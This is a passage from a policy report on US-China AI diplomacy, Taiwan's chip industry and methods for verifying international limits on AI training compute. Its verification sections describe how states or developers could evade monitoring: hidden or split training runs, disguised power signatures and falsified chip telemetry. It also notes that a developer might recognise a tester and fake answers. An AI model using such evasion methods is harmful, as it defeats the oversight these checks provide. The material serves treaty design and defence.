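Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking vary with the definition and the year. The often repeated figure of 92% is Taiwan's share of factory capacity in 2019 for processors in the generations below 10 nanometers, according to a 2021 study by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group. The same organizations later estimated 69% for 2022, with South Korea holding the rest, and projected that Taiwan would have 47% and the United States 28% by 2032. TSMC alone took about 71% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the third quarter of 2025, according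 to the research firm TrendForce, but that figure includes older kinds of chips.

Chip production in the United States is growing. TSMC's first factory in Arizona began volume production in late 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia showed the first wafer made there for its Blackwell AI chips. TSMC plans to eventually put about 30% of its most advanced capacity in Arizona. But an AI processor must also be joined to memory chips, a step called advanced packaging, and the capacity for that is still concentrated in Taiwan. Companies plan to open large packaging plants in Arizona later in the decade. Until those open, many processors made in Arizona will have to be shipped across the Pacific for packaging.

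China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, makes AI processors for Huawei. It cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses to print the finest patterns, so it uses older equipment, which takes more steps and produces more defective chips. Some of China's "domestic" AI chips also came from Taiwan, because Huawei obtained many processors from TSMC through an intermediary until TSMC cut that customer off in late 2024.

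A blockade could stop Taiwan's chip production without damaging any factories. The island imports more than 95% of its energy. Nearly half of its electricity comes from natural gas that arrives by ship, and its tanks hold less than two weeks' supply. Chip factories need uninterrupted power, imported chemicals and spare parts, and they would also have trouble shipping their chips. *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026) cites a February analysis by Bloomberg Economics that found a conflict could severely curtail the world's access to chips for cars, aircraft, phones and AI data centers.

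In the United States, existing data centers would keep running, but plans to build more would stall for lack of chips. Developers would have to divide a nearly fixed amount of compute between training new models and serving customers. Chinese developers would lose the H200, which TSMC makes, and probably the American compute they rent in other countries. They would keep SMIC's output if SMIC could still get foreign materials and parts. If Beijing had blockaded Taiwan, sanctions might well cut off those supplies.

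China would therefore gain ground, but slowly. Suppose the United States starts with seven times as much compute as China, in line with the estimate cited earlier. If the American stock stops growing and China's grows by 50% a year from its own factories, the American advantage would shrink to 4.7 times after one year and 3.1 times after two, and would disappear after almost five. The growth rates are invented, but the calculation shows that a blockade would affect future compute much more than present compute.

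Taiwanese officials use the island's role in chipmaking to argue for American protection. A senior diplomat said after the September summit that the United States had a national interest in arming Taiwan to protect its freedom and keep semiconductors flowing to the world (AsiaOne's *Arming Taiwan an important US interest, Taipei official says after Trump-Xi summit* (2026)). In the DigiChina forum, Aidan Powers-Riggs of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called Taiwan's position in the AI era paradoxical because Xi is determined to dictate the island's political future just as it becomes more central to the world's supply chains.

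The concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan would also complicate an AI treaty. A limit on compute would be easier to enforce with production records from TSMC, but the company is under the authority of a government that Beijing refuses to recognize. APEC offers a partial precedent, since Taiwan takes part as an economy rather than a state, under the name "Chinese Taipei". Beijing might accept a similar arrangement for chips, but Taipei would want something in return for sharing the records of its most valuable company.

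### The war both militaries are preparing for

Governments find it hardest to accept limits on military AI where they expect to need it, which for both the United States and China is the Taiwan Strait. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, and presented it as a way to counter China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, said in 2024 that he wanted to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape" to delay a Chinese invasion. China's armed forces are building their own drones, uncrewed submarines and AI tools for command. In 2023 CIA director William Burns said that Xi Jinping had told China's military to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, but added that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade.

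A war in the Taiwan Strait would favor autonomous systems. Each side would jam the other's radio links, which would disable drones that need a distant operator but not drones that find and attack ships by themselves. Speed would also matter, because an invasion fleet might need only hours to cross, and software can pick out targets in satellite and radar data faster than analysts can. A rule that a person must approve every strike would therefore limit both militaries most in the war they are planning for.

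Limits on military AI would not hurt the United States and China equally in a war over Taiwan. The United States wants drones partly because it would be fighting thousands of miles from home against a larger local force, so a ban on autonomous swarms might favor China. The United States might benefit from a ban on AI in long-range targeting, if Chinese missile crews rely on AI to find aircraft carriers. Each government would therefore try to write limits that hurt the other. The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement avoids this dispute because it does not specify how much involvement is required.

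The two countries have more room to agree on accidents in peacetime. Susan Thornton, a former American diplomat, writes in the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026) that incidents involving uncrewed vehicles have become more frequent in the western Pacific and that AI will make them more likely to escalate. She wants the two militaries to discuss these systems and their controls before a crisis. They can draw on their experience from December 2016, when a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and China returned it five days later after diplomatic protests. No one was aboard, which made the seizure less dangerous but perhaps more tempting. The natural place to agree on rules for such encounters is the maritime safety meetings, which Beijing canceled for 20 months after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

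### Could AI tempt a government to act early?

Some analysts worry that a large lead in AI, or the fear of one, could start a war. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, Chinese leaders who have fallen behind consider blockading or invading Taiwan to cut off America's supply of chips. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued the same year that governments would sabotage a rival's AI project, or even bomb its data centers, to avoid falling under the rival's control.

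Applied to Taiwan, the argument is that advanced AI will give whoever has it first a decisive military advantage, and the government that is behind expects its position to get worse every year. Taking or blockading Taiwan would deprive the leader of chips, so fighting looks less dangerous than waiting. In an American version, Washington would act instead, perhaps by destroying Taiwan's chip factories to keep China from capturing them, or by using a temporary lead to settle the dispute on its own terms.

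States sometimes attack because they expect their position to worsen. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 after an American oil embargo convinced its leaders that their country would only get weaker. Chinese officials already describe the American chip controls as an effort to contain their country. But states more often let the chance to attack pass. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear program in 1963 and 1964, before its first test, and decided against it.

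The argument is weakest on timing. A blockade would reduce the leader's future supply of chips but hardly affect those already installed. If a decisive breakthrough were months away, American developers would already own the hardware for it, and a blockade would come too late. If it were ten years away, Beijing would have time to build its own chip industry, which is cheaper and much safer than a war. The argument therefore works only if the breakthrough is somewhere in between, and Beijing would have to be confident that it had judged the timing correctly.

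Other steps in the argument are doubtful too. Nobody has shown that a lead in AI would be decisive against a country with nuclear weapons. Neither government can see exactly how advanced the other's AI is. Beijing would also have easier ways to slow an American project, such as hacking or stealing the model, before starting a war that would wreck its own trade.

China's published conditions for using force do not mention technology. Its Anti-Secession Law of 2005 allows "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes, if a major event brings secession about, or if the chances of peaceful unification are exhausted. China might not announce that fear of American AI was among its reasons for attacking Taiwan, but for now the argument that such fear could lead to an attack rests on theory and scenarios. AI seems more likely to affect a war that began for political reasons, by persuading one side's generals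 that they could win quickly.

### Taiwan at the 2026 summits

The main dispute over Taiwan in 2026 was about US arms sales. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced an $11 billion package for Taiwan, the largest ever. Beijing imposed sanctions on American defense companies and held live-fire exercises around the island, but did not cancel Trump's planned visit. In January Congress informally cleared a second package, worth about $14 billion. The White House must formally notify Congress before that sale can proceed, and had not done so by early November, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan* (2026).

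At the Beijing summit in May, Xi told Trump that Taiwan was the most important issue between their countries and warned of conflict if Washington mishandled it. Trump said that he "heard him out" on his opposition to Taiwanese independence and "didn't make a comment" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Trump also called US arms sales to Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip" and said he and Xi had discussed them "in great detail". The German Marshall Fund's analysts consider this at odds with the spirit of the Six Assurances, President Reagan's 1982 promises to Taiwan, which rule out consulting Beijing on arms sales.

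The two governments described the May meeting differently. The White House's account did not mention Taiwan, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that American policy had not changed (Fox News, 2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the Chinese side had "sensed" that the United States does not "support or accept" Taiwan moving toward independence (TRT World, 2026). The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, concluded from these differences that the truce was fragile.

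Both governments care a good deal about how the United States words its position on Taiwan's independence. The United States has long said it does "not support" independence, which leaves the outcome to China and Taiwan. China wants it to say it "opposes" independence, which would put the United States on China's side of the question. At the White House in September, Xi urged Trump to "maintain the correct position of opposing" it, but Trump did not adopt the phrase. According to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026), even Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported after the Shenzhen meeting only that Trump had said the United States does not support independence.

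Beijing had more success on arms sales. In June, sources told Razdan (*No call with Taiwan, no new arms sales*, 2026) that there was no sign Trump would call Lai and upset the calm before Xi's visit. In September, China told the United States that it would cancel the Washington summit if any new sale went through first, according to several people familiar with the relationship cited in a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo (The Straits Times, *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales*, 2026). Newtalk's Taiwanese version of the report, *共同社：北京威脅華府 若批准新對台軍售將取消習川會* (2026), adds that a framework for AI safety talks was likely to be among the top items on the agenda. Canceling the summit would have meant losing, or at least delaying, the AI Dialogue and the incident channel.

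Trump approved no arms sales to Taiwan, and the summit went ahead. Sources had expected Xi to ask for more when they met. Hunnicutt, Lee and Blanchard (2026) reported in *China's Xi expected to press Trump to halt Taiwan arms sales* that Xi would invoke a 1982 joint statement in which Washington said it intended to reduce its arms sales gradually. After the summit, analysts told Focus Taiwan that the White House might keep waiting to approve sales because the presidents were due to meet twice more before the end of the year (*U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings*, 2026).

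In Shenzhen, Xi proposed AI as an area for cooperation and, in the same conversation, said that Washington must "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid "great turbulence", according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026). Trump had not yet approved the $14 billion package.

Besides diplomacy, a shortage of munitions may explain part of the delay. The administration says that US forces need the munitions for the war with Iran. Kuo Yu-jen, who directs a research institute in Taiwan, said that American factories "just can't produce so many of these missiles in a short period" (ABC News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (2026)). According to the same report, the $11 billion package is moving forward, and Taiwan received five long-delayed F-16 fighters in October and November. Taiwan's defense minister said in late September that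 American arms sales policy had not changed (ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026)). But a shortage of missiles does not prevent a president from notifying Congress of a sale whose deliveries are years away, and Trump described the package as a bargaining chip.

### Resilience or a truce?

The United States and China can evidently hold AI talks and reach some agreements despite the usual level of hostility over Taiwan. The Geneva talks of May 2024 took place six days before Lai's inauguration, which Beijing answered with large military exercises around the island. Biden and Xi reached their Lima understanding a month after another round of exercises. In 2026 the two governments agreed on a dialogue, an incident channel and a principle for military AI without settling anything about Taiwan.

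The events of 2026 are still poor evidence that cooperation would survive a real clash. Beijing said what would make it cancel the summit, and Washington did not do it, so whether Beijing would have cancelled is unknown. The threat may have been a bluff, since China also wanted lower tariffs and fewer export controls, and one of Kyodo's sources described its attitude as generally cooperative. But Beijing had followed through in 2022 and 2024.

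Several analysts think 2026 was calm because calm suited both leaders. Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the National Committee on American Foreign Policy collection, calls it a "tactical truce" that each side is using to prepare for the next round of competition, and warns that a détente driven by two leaders could end "at a leader's whim". CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) similarly interprets Xi's position in May as an attempt to extend the trade truce and buy time. This explanation fits the available evidence better because it accounts for Trump's delay on arms and for Beijing's restraint, including its decision to keep talking while protesting against the November chip rule.

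If AI talks depend on holding back arms for Taiwan, they will also draw opposition in Washington. The German Marshall Fund analysts write that China sees the hold as proof that it has a say in the timing of sales, and that the longer Trump waits to lift it, the angrier China will be. They recommend notifying Congress soon, starting with a small part of the package. American supporters of Taiwan could reasonably ask whether an unfinished incident channel justifies delaying $14 billion in arms.

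After the Miami meeting, the presidents' last of the year, the White House will have less reason to delay an arms sale to Taiwan. Hsiao expects tensions to rise again before Taiwan's elections in 2028. If the White House notifies Congress of a sale in early 2027, it should become clear fairly quickly whether the AI Dialogue can survive one. Beijing could respond with sanctions and military exercises, as it did in December 2025, or it could do as it did in 2022 and cut off the channels the two countries would most need if an exercise went wrong.

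## Why is AI harder to verify than missiles or nuclear material?

A limit on AI could not rely on goodwill to survive a crisis over Taiwan, so each government would want its own evidence that the other was complying. American and Soviet leaders had such evidence about missiles because satellites could photograph the silos. Satellites can also photograph data centers, but they cannot show the computation inside that a limit on AI would restrict.

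### What would there be to check?

An agreement could cover the chips a country owns, the training runs it carries out, the tests a developer performs before releasing a model, the security of the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which anyone running it needs), and how people use the model afterward.

| Object | Evidence it leaves | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | Sales records, buildings, power lines, cooling equipment | Smuggled chips may have no paper trail |
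| Training runs | Power use, traffic between chips, logs, saved copies of the model | The same chips also run finished models for customers |
| Tests before release | Test results and records | Whether the developer tested the model it later deployed |
| Security of weights | Access logs, security audits | A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place |
| Uses after release | The developer's usage logs, reports of incidents | Nobody logs what an open-weight model does on a private computer |

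*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains why trying a rival's products would not be enough to verify its AI work. Developers and governments can run models that they never offer to the public, a dishonest developer may recognize a tester and fake the answers, and a model's answers do not show how it was trained.

Baker and colleagues distinguish four ways to cheat on rules about chips and training runs. A developer could lie about what it trained, or describe it honestly and hope nobody notices that it breaks a rule. It could also make unreported use of a known data center or build a secret one. A cheater would choose whichever carried the least risk, so guarding well against only three would achieve little.

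A country that destroyed a dangerous AI model as promised could not prove that it had, because the weights of even the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on one ordinary drive, and normal training leaves copies on many chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes verified deletion as unsolved. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development.

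### Why were missiles and plutonium easier?

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to negotiate a freeze on missiles in 1964 but agreed to similar limits in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which ended in 1972. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the difference to better satellites. The missiles stood in fixed silos, so each country could count the other's without asking permission.

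The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned smaller missiles on mobile launchers, which crews could move at night. Satellites alone could not verify the ban, so the United States and the Soviet Union had to admit each other's inspectors.

Nuclear material resembles AI more closely than missiles do, because the same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. A senior American official argued in 1967 that the United States could often locate a foreign nuclear facility by itself but usually needed an inspection to tell what went on inside. Similarly, a country can often locate a foreign data center by itself but usually can't tell what it is being used for without an inspection.

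Nuclear inspectors work with a stable threshold. For decades, the International Atomic Energy Agency has used 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount needed for a first bomb, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year. Inspectors can also detect stolen plutonium by weighing what remains, but someone who steals a copy of an AI model leaves the original intact.

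### When inspections give away too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control often fails because monitoring strong enough to catch cheating also exposes secrets that would help an attacker. In their model, one state might arm secretly while another monitors it. A deal can work only if monitoring catches cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal.

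Suppose deterring a state from cheating requires a 60% chance of detection. If the state can safely allow monitoring that gives an 80% chance, the two sides can agree on any level from 60% to 80%. If it can safely allow only 40%, they can't reach a deal, even though both would prefer one to an arms race. If satellites alone provide 60%, the two sides don't need inspections.

Coe and Vaynman also conclude that if inspections revealed only cheating, a deal would be possible however much a state stood to gain by breaking it, because that state could safely open everything to inspectors. The danger of exposing other secrets keeps states from doing so.

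Iraq is their clearest example. It had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, who wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that protected him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

In the INF negotiations, the United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realized it could not accept them in its own factories. The two sides settled for narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

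Inspections are more dangerous for AI than for missiles in one respect, because an inspector who copied a model's weights would have the model, while a Soviet inspector could not take an American missile home. The US and Chinese governments have quarreled over hacking and copied models, so neither is likely to let the other's experts examine a training run directly. They might be more willing to declare where their data centers are. Baker and colleagues consider that information much less sensitive than what the data centers compute, and they note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

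The theory does not fit AI perfectly. It concerns governments protecting military secrets, while many of the secrets in an AI data center belong to companies. It also assumes that when a state succeeds in arming, everyone learns of it at once. But a government could train a powerful model and hide it, which would make cheating more attractive than the theory implies. The theory also leaves out false alarms, though permitted work in a data center could easily look like a banned training run.

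Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less threatening where private companies own the sites and a free press already reports on them. That describes the United States better than China. During the Cold War, the same difference in openness led Washington generally to favor inspections and Moscow to resist them, and Beijing may resist them too.

### When civilian and military technology look alike

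According to a later theory that Vaynman helped develop, the prospects for arms control depend on two properties of the technology. If the military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors need to examine them more closely. Close inspection is more dangerous if the technology is widespread in the armed forces and the economy, because inspectors will come across secrets unrelated to the agreement.

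| Technology | Military version easy to recognize? | Widely used? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles from the 1970s | Yes | No | Limits, with satellites to check them |
| Warships between the world wars | Yes | Yes | Limits, with no inspections |
| Nuclear technology | No | No | Limits, with intrusive inspections |
| Cyber weapons, modern drones, anti-satellite weapons | No | Yes | No arms control agreements |

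AI seems to belong in the last row. Soldiers and office workers can use the same model on the same chips, and both the armed forces and the economy are adopting AI quickly. On this theory, the two governments would find it very hard to agree on inspections of AI in general.

But an agreement could limit just the size of the largest AI training runs, which only a few companies carry out. If the limit applied to civilian and military developers alike, inspectors would not have to tell one from the other. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility for the 1920s and 1930s, when countries could not reliably check limits on mechanized armies because civilian factories could switch to making military vehicles. The great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, but this would have hurt their economies too much.

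A cap on training runs would have the same drawback, though a milder one. Inspectors would still need to tell training apart from answering customers' requests, which uses the same chips.

### How many chips does a large training run need?

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, in line with the figures in Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* Assume that the developer gets 40% of that speed in practice. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

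10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per chip per day

10²⁶ / (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

The developer could finish the run with 29,000 chips in 100 days. Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s and their supporting equipment need about 150 megawatts, so 29,000 would need about 43 megawatts. Satellites reliably find data centers above roughly 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The 29,000-chip data center would be hard to hide, although a cheater could use only 10,000 chips and take 290 days.

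Developers also keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute required falls to a third each year, two years later a developer could match the model by running about 3,200 chips for 100 days. The chips would draw less than 5 megawatts, and satellites might miss them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the yearly gain at threefold, but other estimates vary widely. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach finds a gain of only about 1.6 times a year when the data and model size stay the same. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in computing, published *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. In it, Anson Ho's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. His estimate includes improvements in data and in the training that follows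 the main run. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is based on the least compute any developer has used to match an earlier level of capability.

The table applies each rate to the example.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source | Chips needed after two years | Time until 10,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Gundlach | 11,300 | 2.3 years |
| 3 times | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 3,200 | 12 months |
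| 10 times | Epoch AI | 290 | 6 months |
| 60 times | MIRI | 8 | 3 months |

The highest rate probably overstates what a cheater could do. It applies to developers catching up with existing models, who can use distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of a larger one's abilities with 3% of the training compute. If everyone else respected the cap, a cheater trying to exceed it would have no stronger model to imitate.

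Some efficiency gains may also depend on large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The Transformer needed about 6 times less compute in a tiny run and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. A cap on compute might therefore also slow efficiency gains. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, so applying the result to runs of 10²³ means extrapolating by a factor of 100,000.

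Even if efficiency only triples each year, the example falls out of the satellites' reliable range within 12 months. A dollar also buys about 49% more chip performance each year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Together, these two trends would cut the cost of the hidden hardware by about 95% in two years.

A cheater might also hide the run at a site inspectors already know about. The largest known data center has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At the same 40% utilization, it could complete the run in two days, or in 100 days using 2% of its chips. Inspectors who measured the site's total use with an error of a few percent could miss the slower run.

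### What else weakens a limit on compute?

Developers can divide a training run among several sites. Ten data centers with 2,900 chips each could together complete the run in the example if their connections were good enough, and each would draw a little over 4 megawatts. AI companies still publish research on this technique. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, monitoring smaller ones, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic between sites. Monitoring smaller clusters would be more intrusive, and a skilled adversary might disguise the traffic.

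Models also improve after the main training run. Developers train them further on particular tasks and let them reason for longer before answering. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that, on some tests, reasoning models were as large an advance as the Transformer, and that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. A rule based only on training compute would have treated GPT-5 as less worrying than GPT-4.5. But if dangerous abilities required very long reasoning, developers might need large clusters to use them, and Barnett notes that inspectors could already be watching those clusters.

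Open-weight models also weaken limits on training. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a small cluster can run it, according to Barnett. Once a developer has published the weights, limiting training won't make them unavailable. A secret project could also download such a model and improve it, and would then have to hide only the additional training. People anywhere could do this, including in countries outside the agreement.

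Finally, many chips are already in places outsiders have not identified. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had found the buildings housing 15% of them and traced 15.7 million to their owners. The 29,000 chips in the example are about 0.14% of the worldwide total. Governments could find more than Epoch AI did, since it used public sources and looked only for large sites, while intelligence agencies can also recruit informants and intercept communications.

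### What can't a country hide?

The largest data centers are very hard to conceal. They need power lines that satellites can see, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out, and they give off a great deal of heat. Their cooling equipment is especially conspicuous, and analysts at Epoch AI count the cooling units and their fans in satellite pictures to estimate how much power a site can use. Construction also gives other countries time to react. The sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt.

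A giant data center, like a battleship, is hard to build in secret. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty expected to hear before long about any foreign battleship under construction, and the naval powers limited battleships without inspections. But a battleship was itself the weapon, whereas finding a data center doesn't reveal whether it is training a banned model or answering customers' questions.

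Putting AI chips in an unusual place would not necessarily help a state hide them. Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could train a frontier model on 100,000 H100s on the seabed. Cables could deliver the power and seawater could cool the chips, but large clusters break down often. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s for 54 days, it had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. Technicians often have to replug or clean parts by hand, which they can't do inside a sealed underwater capsule. The researchers conclude that a cheater would more likely put the chips underground or in a building disguised as another industry.

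Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden chips will become impractical before the other parts of verification do. Governments could still track new chips, because so few factories can make them. If they tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. Tracking would mean that China had to admit inspectors to the chip industry it is building to escape American controls.

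Because large sites are visible, the newest and largest training runs are easier to verify than capabilities that can be reproduced with little compute. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that any fixed limit on compute could last indefinitely. They think verification could instead give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defenses before those capabilities spread. Governments could gain more time by restricting chip production or research into efficiency. But a research program needs far less space and power than a data center, and Barnett warns that states that refuse to open military data centers to inspection may do the same with classified research programs.

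## Which verification methods exist, and how close are they to use?

Inspectors could begin counting chips and interviewing data center staff almost at once if governments let them in. But nearly every method for learning what the chips compute still exists only as a design, a simulation or a laboratory test.

In a July 2025 RAND report, Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features inside AI chips, devices that copy network traffic, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. Each layer could in principle verify a whole agreement on its own. The report covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

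*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines which agreements such methods could support. Its assumptions are deliberately pessimistic: developers can split training among many sites with little loss, efficiency improves quickly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI in secret, and a treaty may have to cover those uses too.

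| Method | What it measures | Who holds the device or data | What the inspector learns | What stays secret | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Buildings, power lines, cooling | The inspecting country | Where large sites are | All computation | A way to find small or disguised sites |
| Chip registry and inspections | Serial numbers and locations | Owners keep the list, inspectors check samples | How many chips there are, and where | What the chips do | A registry both countries accept |
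| Features inside chips | Code and data the chip runs | The developer | A signed record of the work | Weights, data and code | Chips that can resist a hostile state |
| Network recorders | Traffic in and out, or between chips | The developer keeps the data, the inspector gets fingerprints | Whether data shown later is genuine | The data itself | The device, and software to analyze the traffic |
| Power sensors | Electric current or power | The inspector, inside the developer's building | Whether the work fits the declaration | Weights, data and code | Tests on large clusters |
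| Re-running samples | Whether a stretch of training gives the recorded result | A jointly guarded facility | Match or mismatch | Weights, data and code | The facility, and defenses against forged records |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What staff know | Inspectors | Contradictions and reports of violations | Anything outside the agreed questions | Legal protection in both countries |

### Counting the chips

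The easiest thing for inspectors to check is where the AI chips are.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement rather than a layer of verification, because a determined state could disguise a data center. Disguising one would cost more money and involve more people, though, and any of those people might reveal it.

Under a chip registry, owners would report each chip's location from manufacture to destruction, and inspectors would check a random sample. The sample can be small. If a site has registered 30,000 chips and secretly moved 1,000 of them away, an inspector who looks for 100 randomly chosen chips has a 97% chance of finding at least one missing.

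*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, concludes that such inspections could start immediately. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left the building. Nuclear inspectors do similar work, and Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) examines each of their tools for lessons about AI. RAND's list of tools includes visiting a building during construction to compare it with its plans, which makes it harder to add a hidden room full of chips.

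Chips sold before the registry began would be harder to trace, especially smuggled ones.

### Security features inside the chips

An AI chip could sign a certificate for each job, recording which code and data produced which model. Approved control software could make the chip do this, and many chips already have secure boot, which is meant to stop them from starting with any other control software.

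A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run a program on their data without showing it to each other. A developer would supply its model and an inspector would supply tests, and each would see only the results. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software.

These features could give the most precise evidence, since every other layer has to infer from outside what a chip is doing. But they have a poor security record. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken the protections of leading companies, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these technologies. A state would have far more resources and would keep the chips in its own buildings.

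Owners usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware itself. If a flaw meant that inspectors could no longer trust the chips, owners might have to replace them. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Devices on the outside

Inspectors can equip existing chips with separate devices, whose makers can put security ahead of speed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a device for the links between a data center and the outside world. It would compute a hash of the traffic, which is a short string that serves as a fingerprint. Anyone with the original data can compute the same hash, but nobody can practically reconstruct the data from it.

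The developer would keep the data, and the inspector would receive only the hashes. Later the inspector could choose some hashes and demand the matching data, which would go to a guarded facility for checking. Altered data would give a different hash. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing a developer who had misreported one record in a thousand, no matter how much traffic there was.

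The published work is a design, not a working device. The device would make it hard to send out the results of secret training inside the building, but would not directly prevent the training itself. Guards or cameras would also be needed to make sure nobody carried the results out another way.

Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links within the group but a very slow link to everything else. The slow link would be enough for answering customers' questions but not for an efficient large training run. Inspectors would need access to the hardware but not to any code, and the limit would probably require only minor changes to existing technology.

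Other devices measure a data center's power use, which rises and falls as a large model trains in repeated steps. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a method that looks for this pattern in simulated readings for a whole facility. With at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of the training runs that operators did not try to hide, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

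The most effective of the eight evasion strategies tested hid training in up to 73% of five-minute samples. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, evasion also took about 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute to train an equally good model.

A probe on a single chip gives more detail. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a test on one Nvidia H200 in which a detector told training apart from other work with 97% accuracy, using models new to it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the chip's current during permitted work and then looked for departures from that recording. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the main test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

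That is an excellent result for one chip, but at the same rate, the 29,000 chips in the earlier example would produce about 3,300 false alarms an hour. A real system would have to combine readings from many chips before anyone investigated.

The test model also had only 168 million parameters, and Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator who kept adjusting the disguise to evade detection, as a state might. The method also relies on a reference recording, and if the operator corrupts it, the monitor can miss hidden training without showing any sign of failure.

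Chips report some figures about their own activity, and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) presents a classifier that uses them. The method needs no new sensor, but the operator controls the chips and could falsify the figures, so other researchers prefer a probe owned by the inspector. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to classify computing work by its power use if a state was trying to hide it. The 2026 results are better than they expected, but come from single chips and simulations.

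### Re-running part of the record

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, while it trains. An inspector could ask for two consecutive checkpoints and the code and data the developer used between them, repeat that stretch of training, and check whether it produces the second checkpoint. Researchers call this proof of learning. The results may match only approximately, because repeating the computation can introduce small numerical differences.

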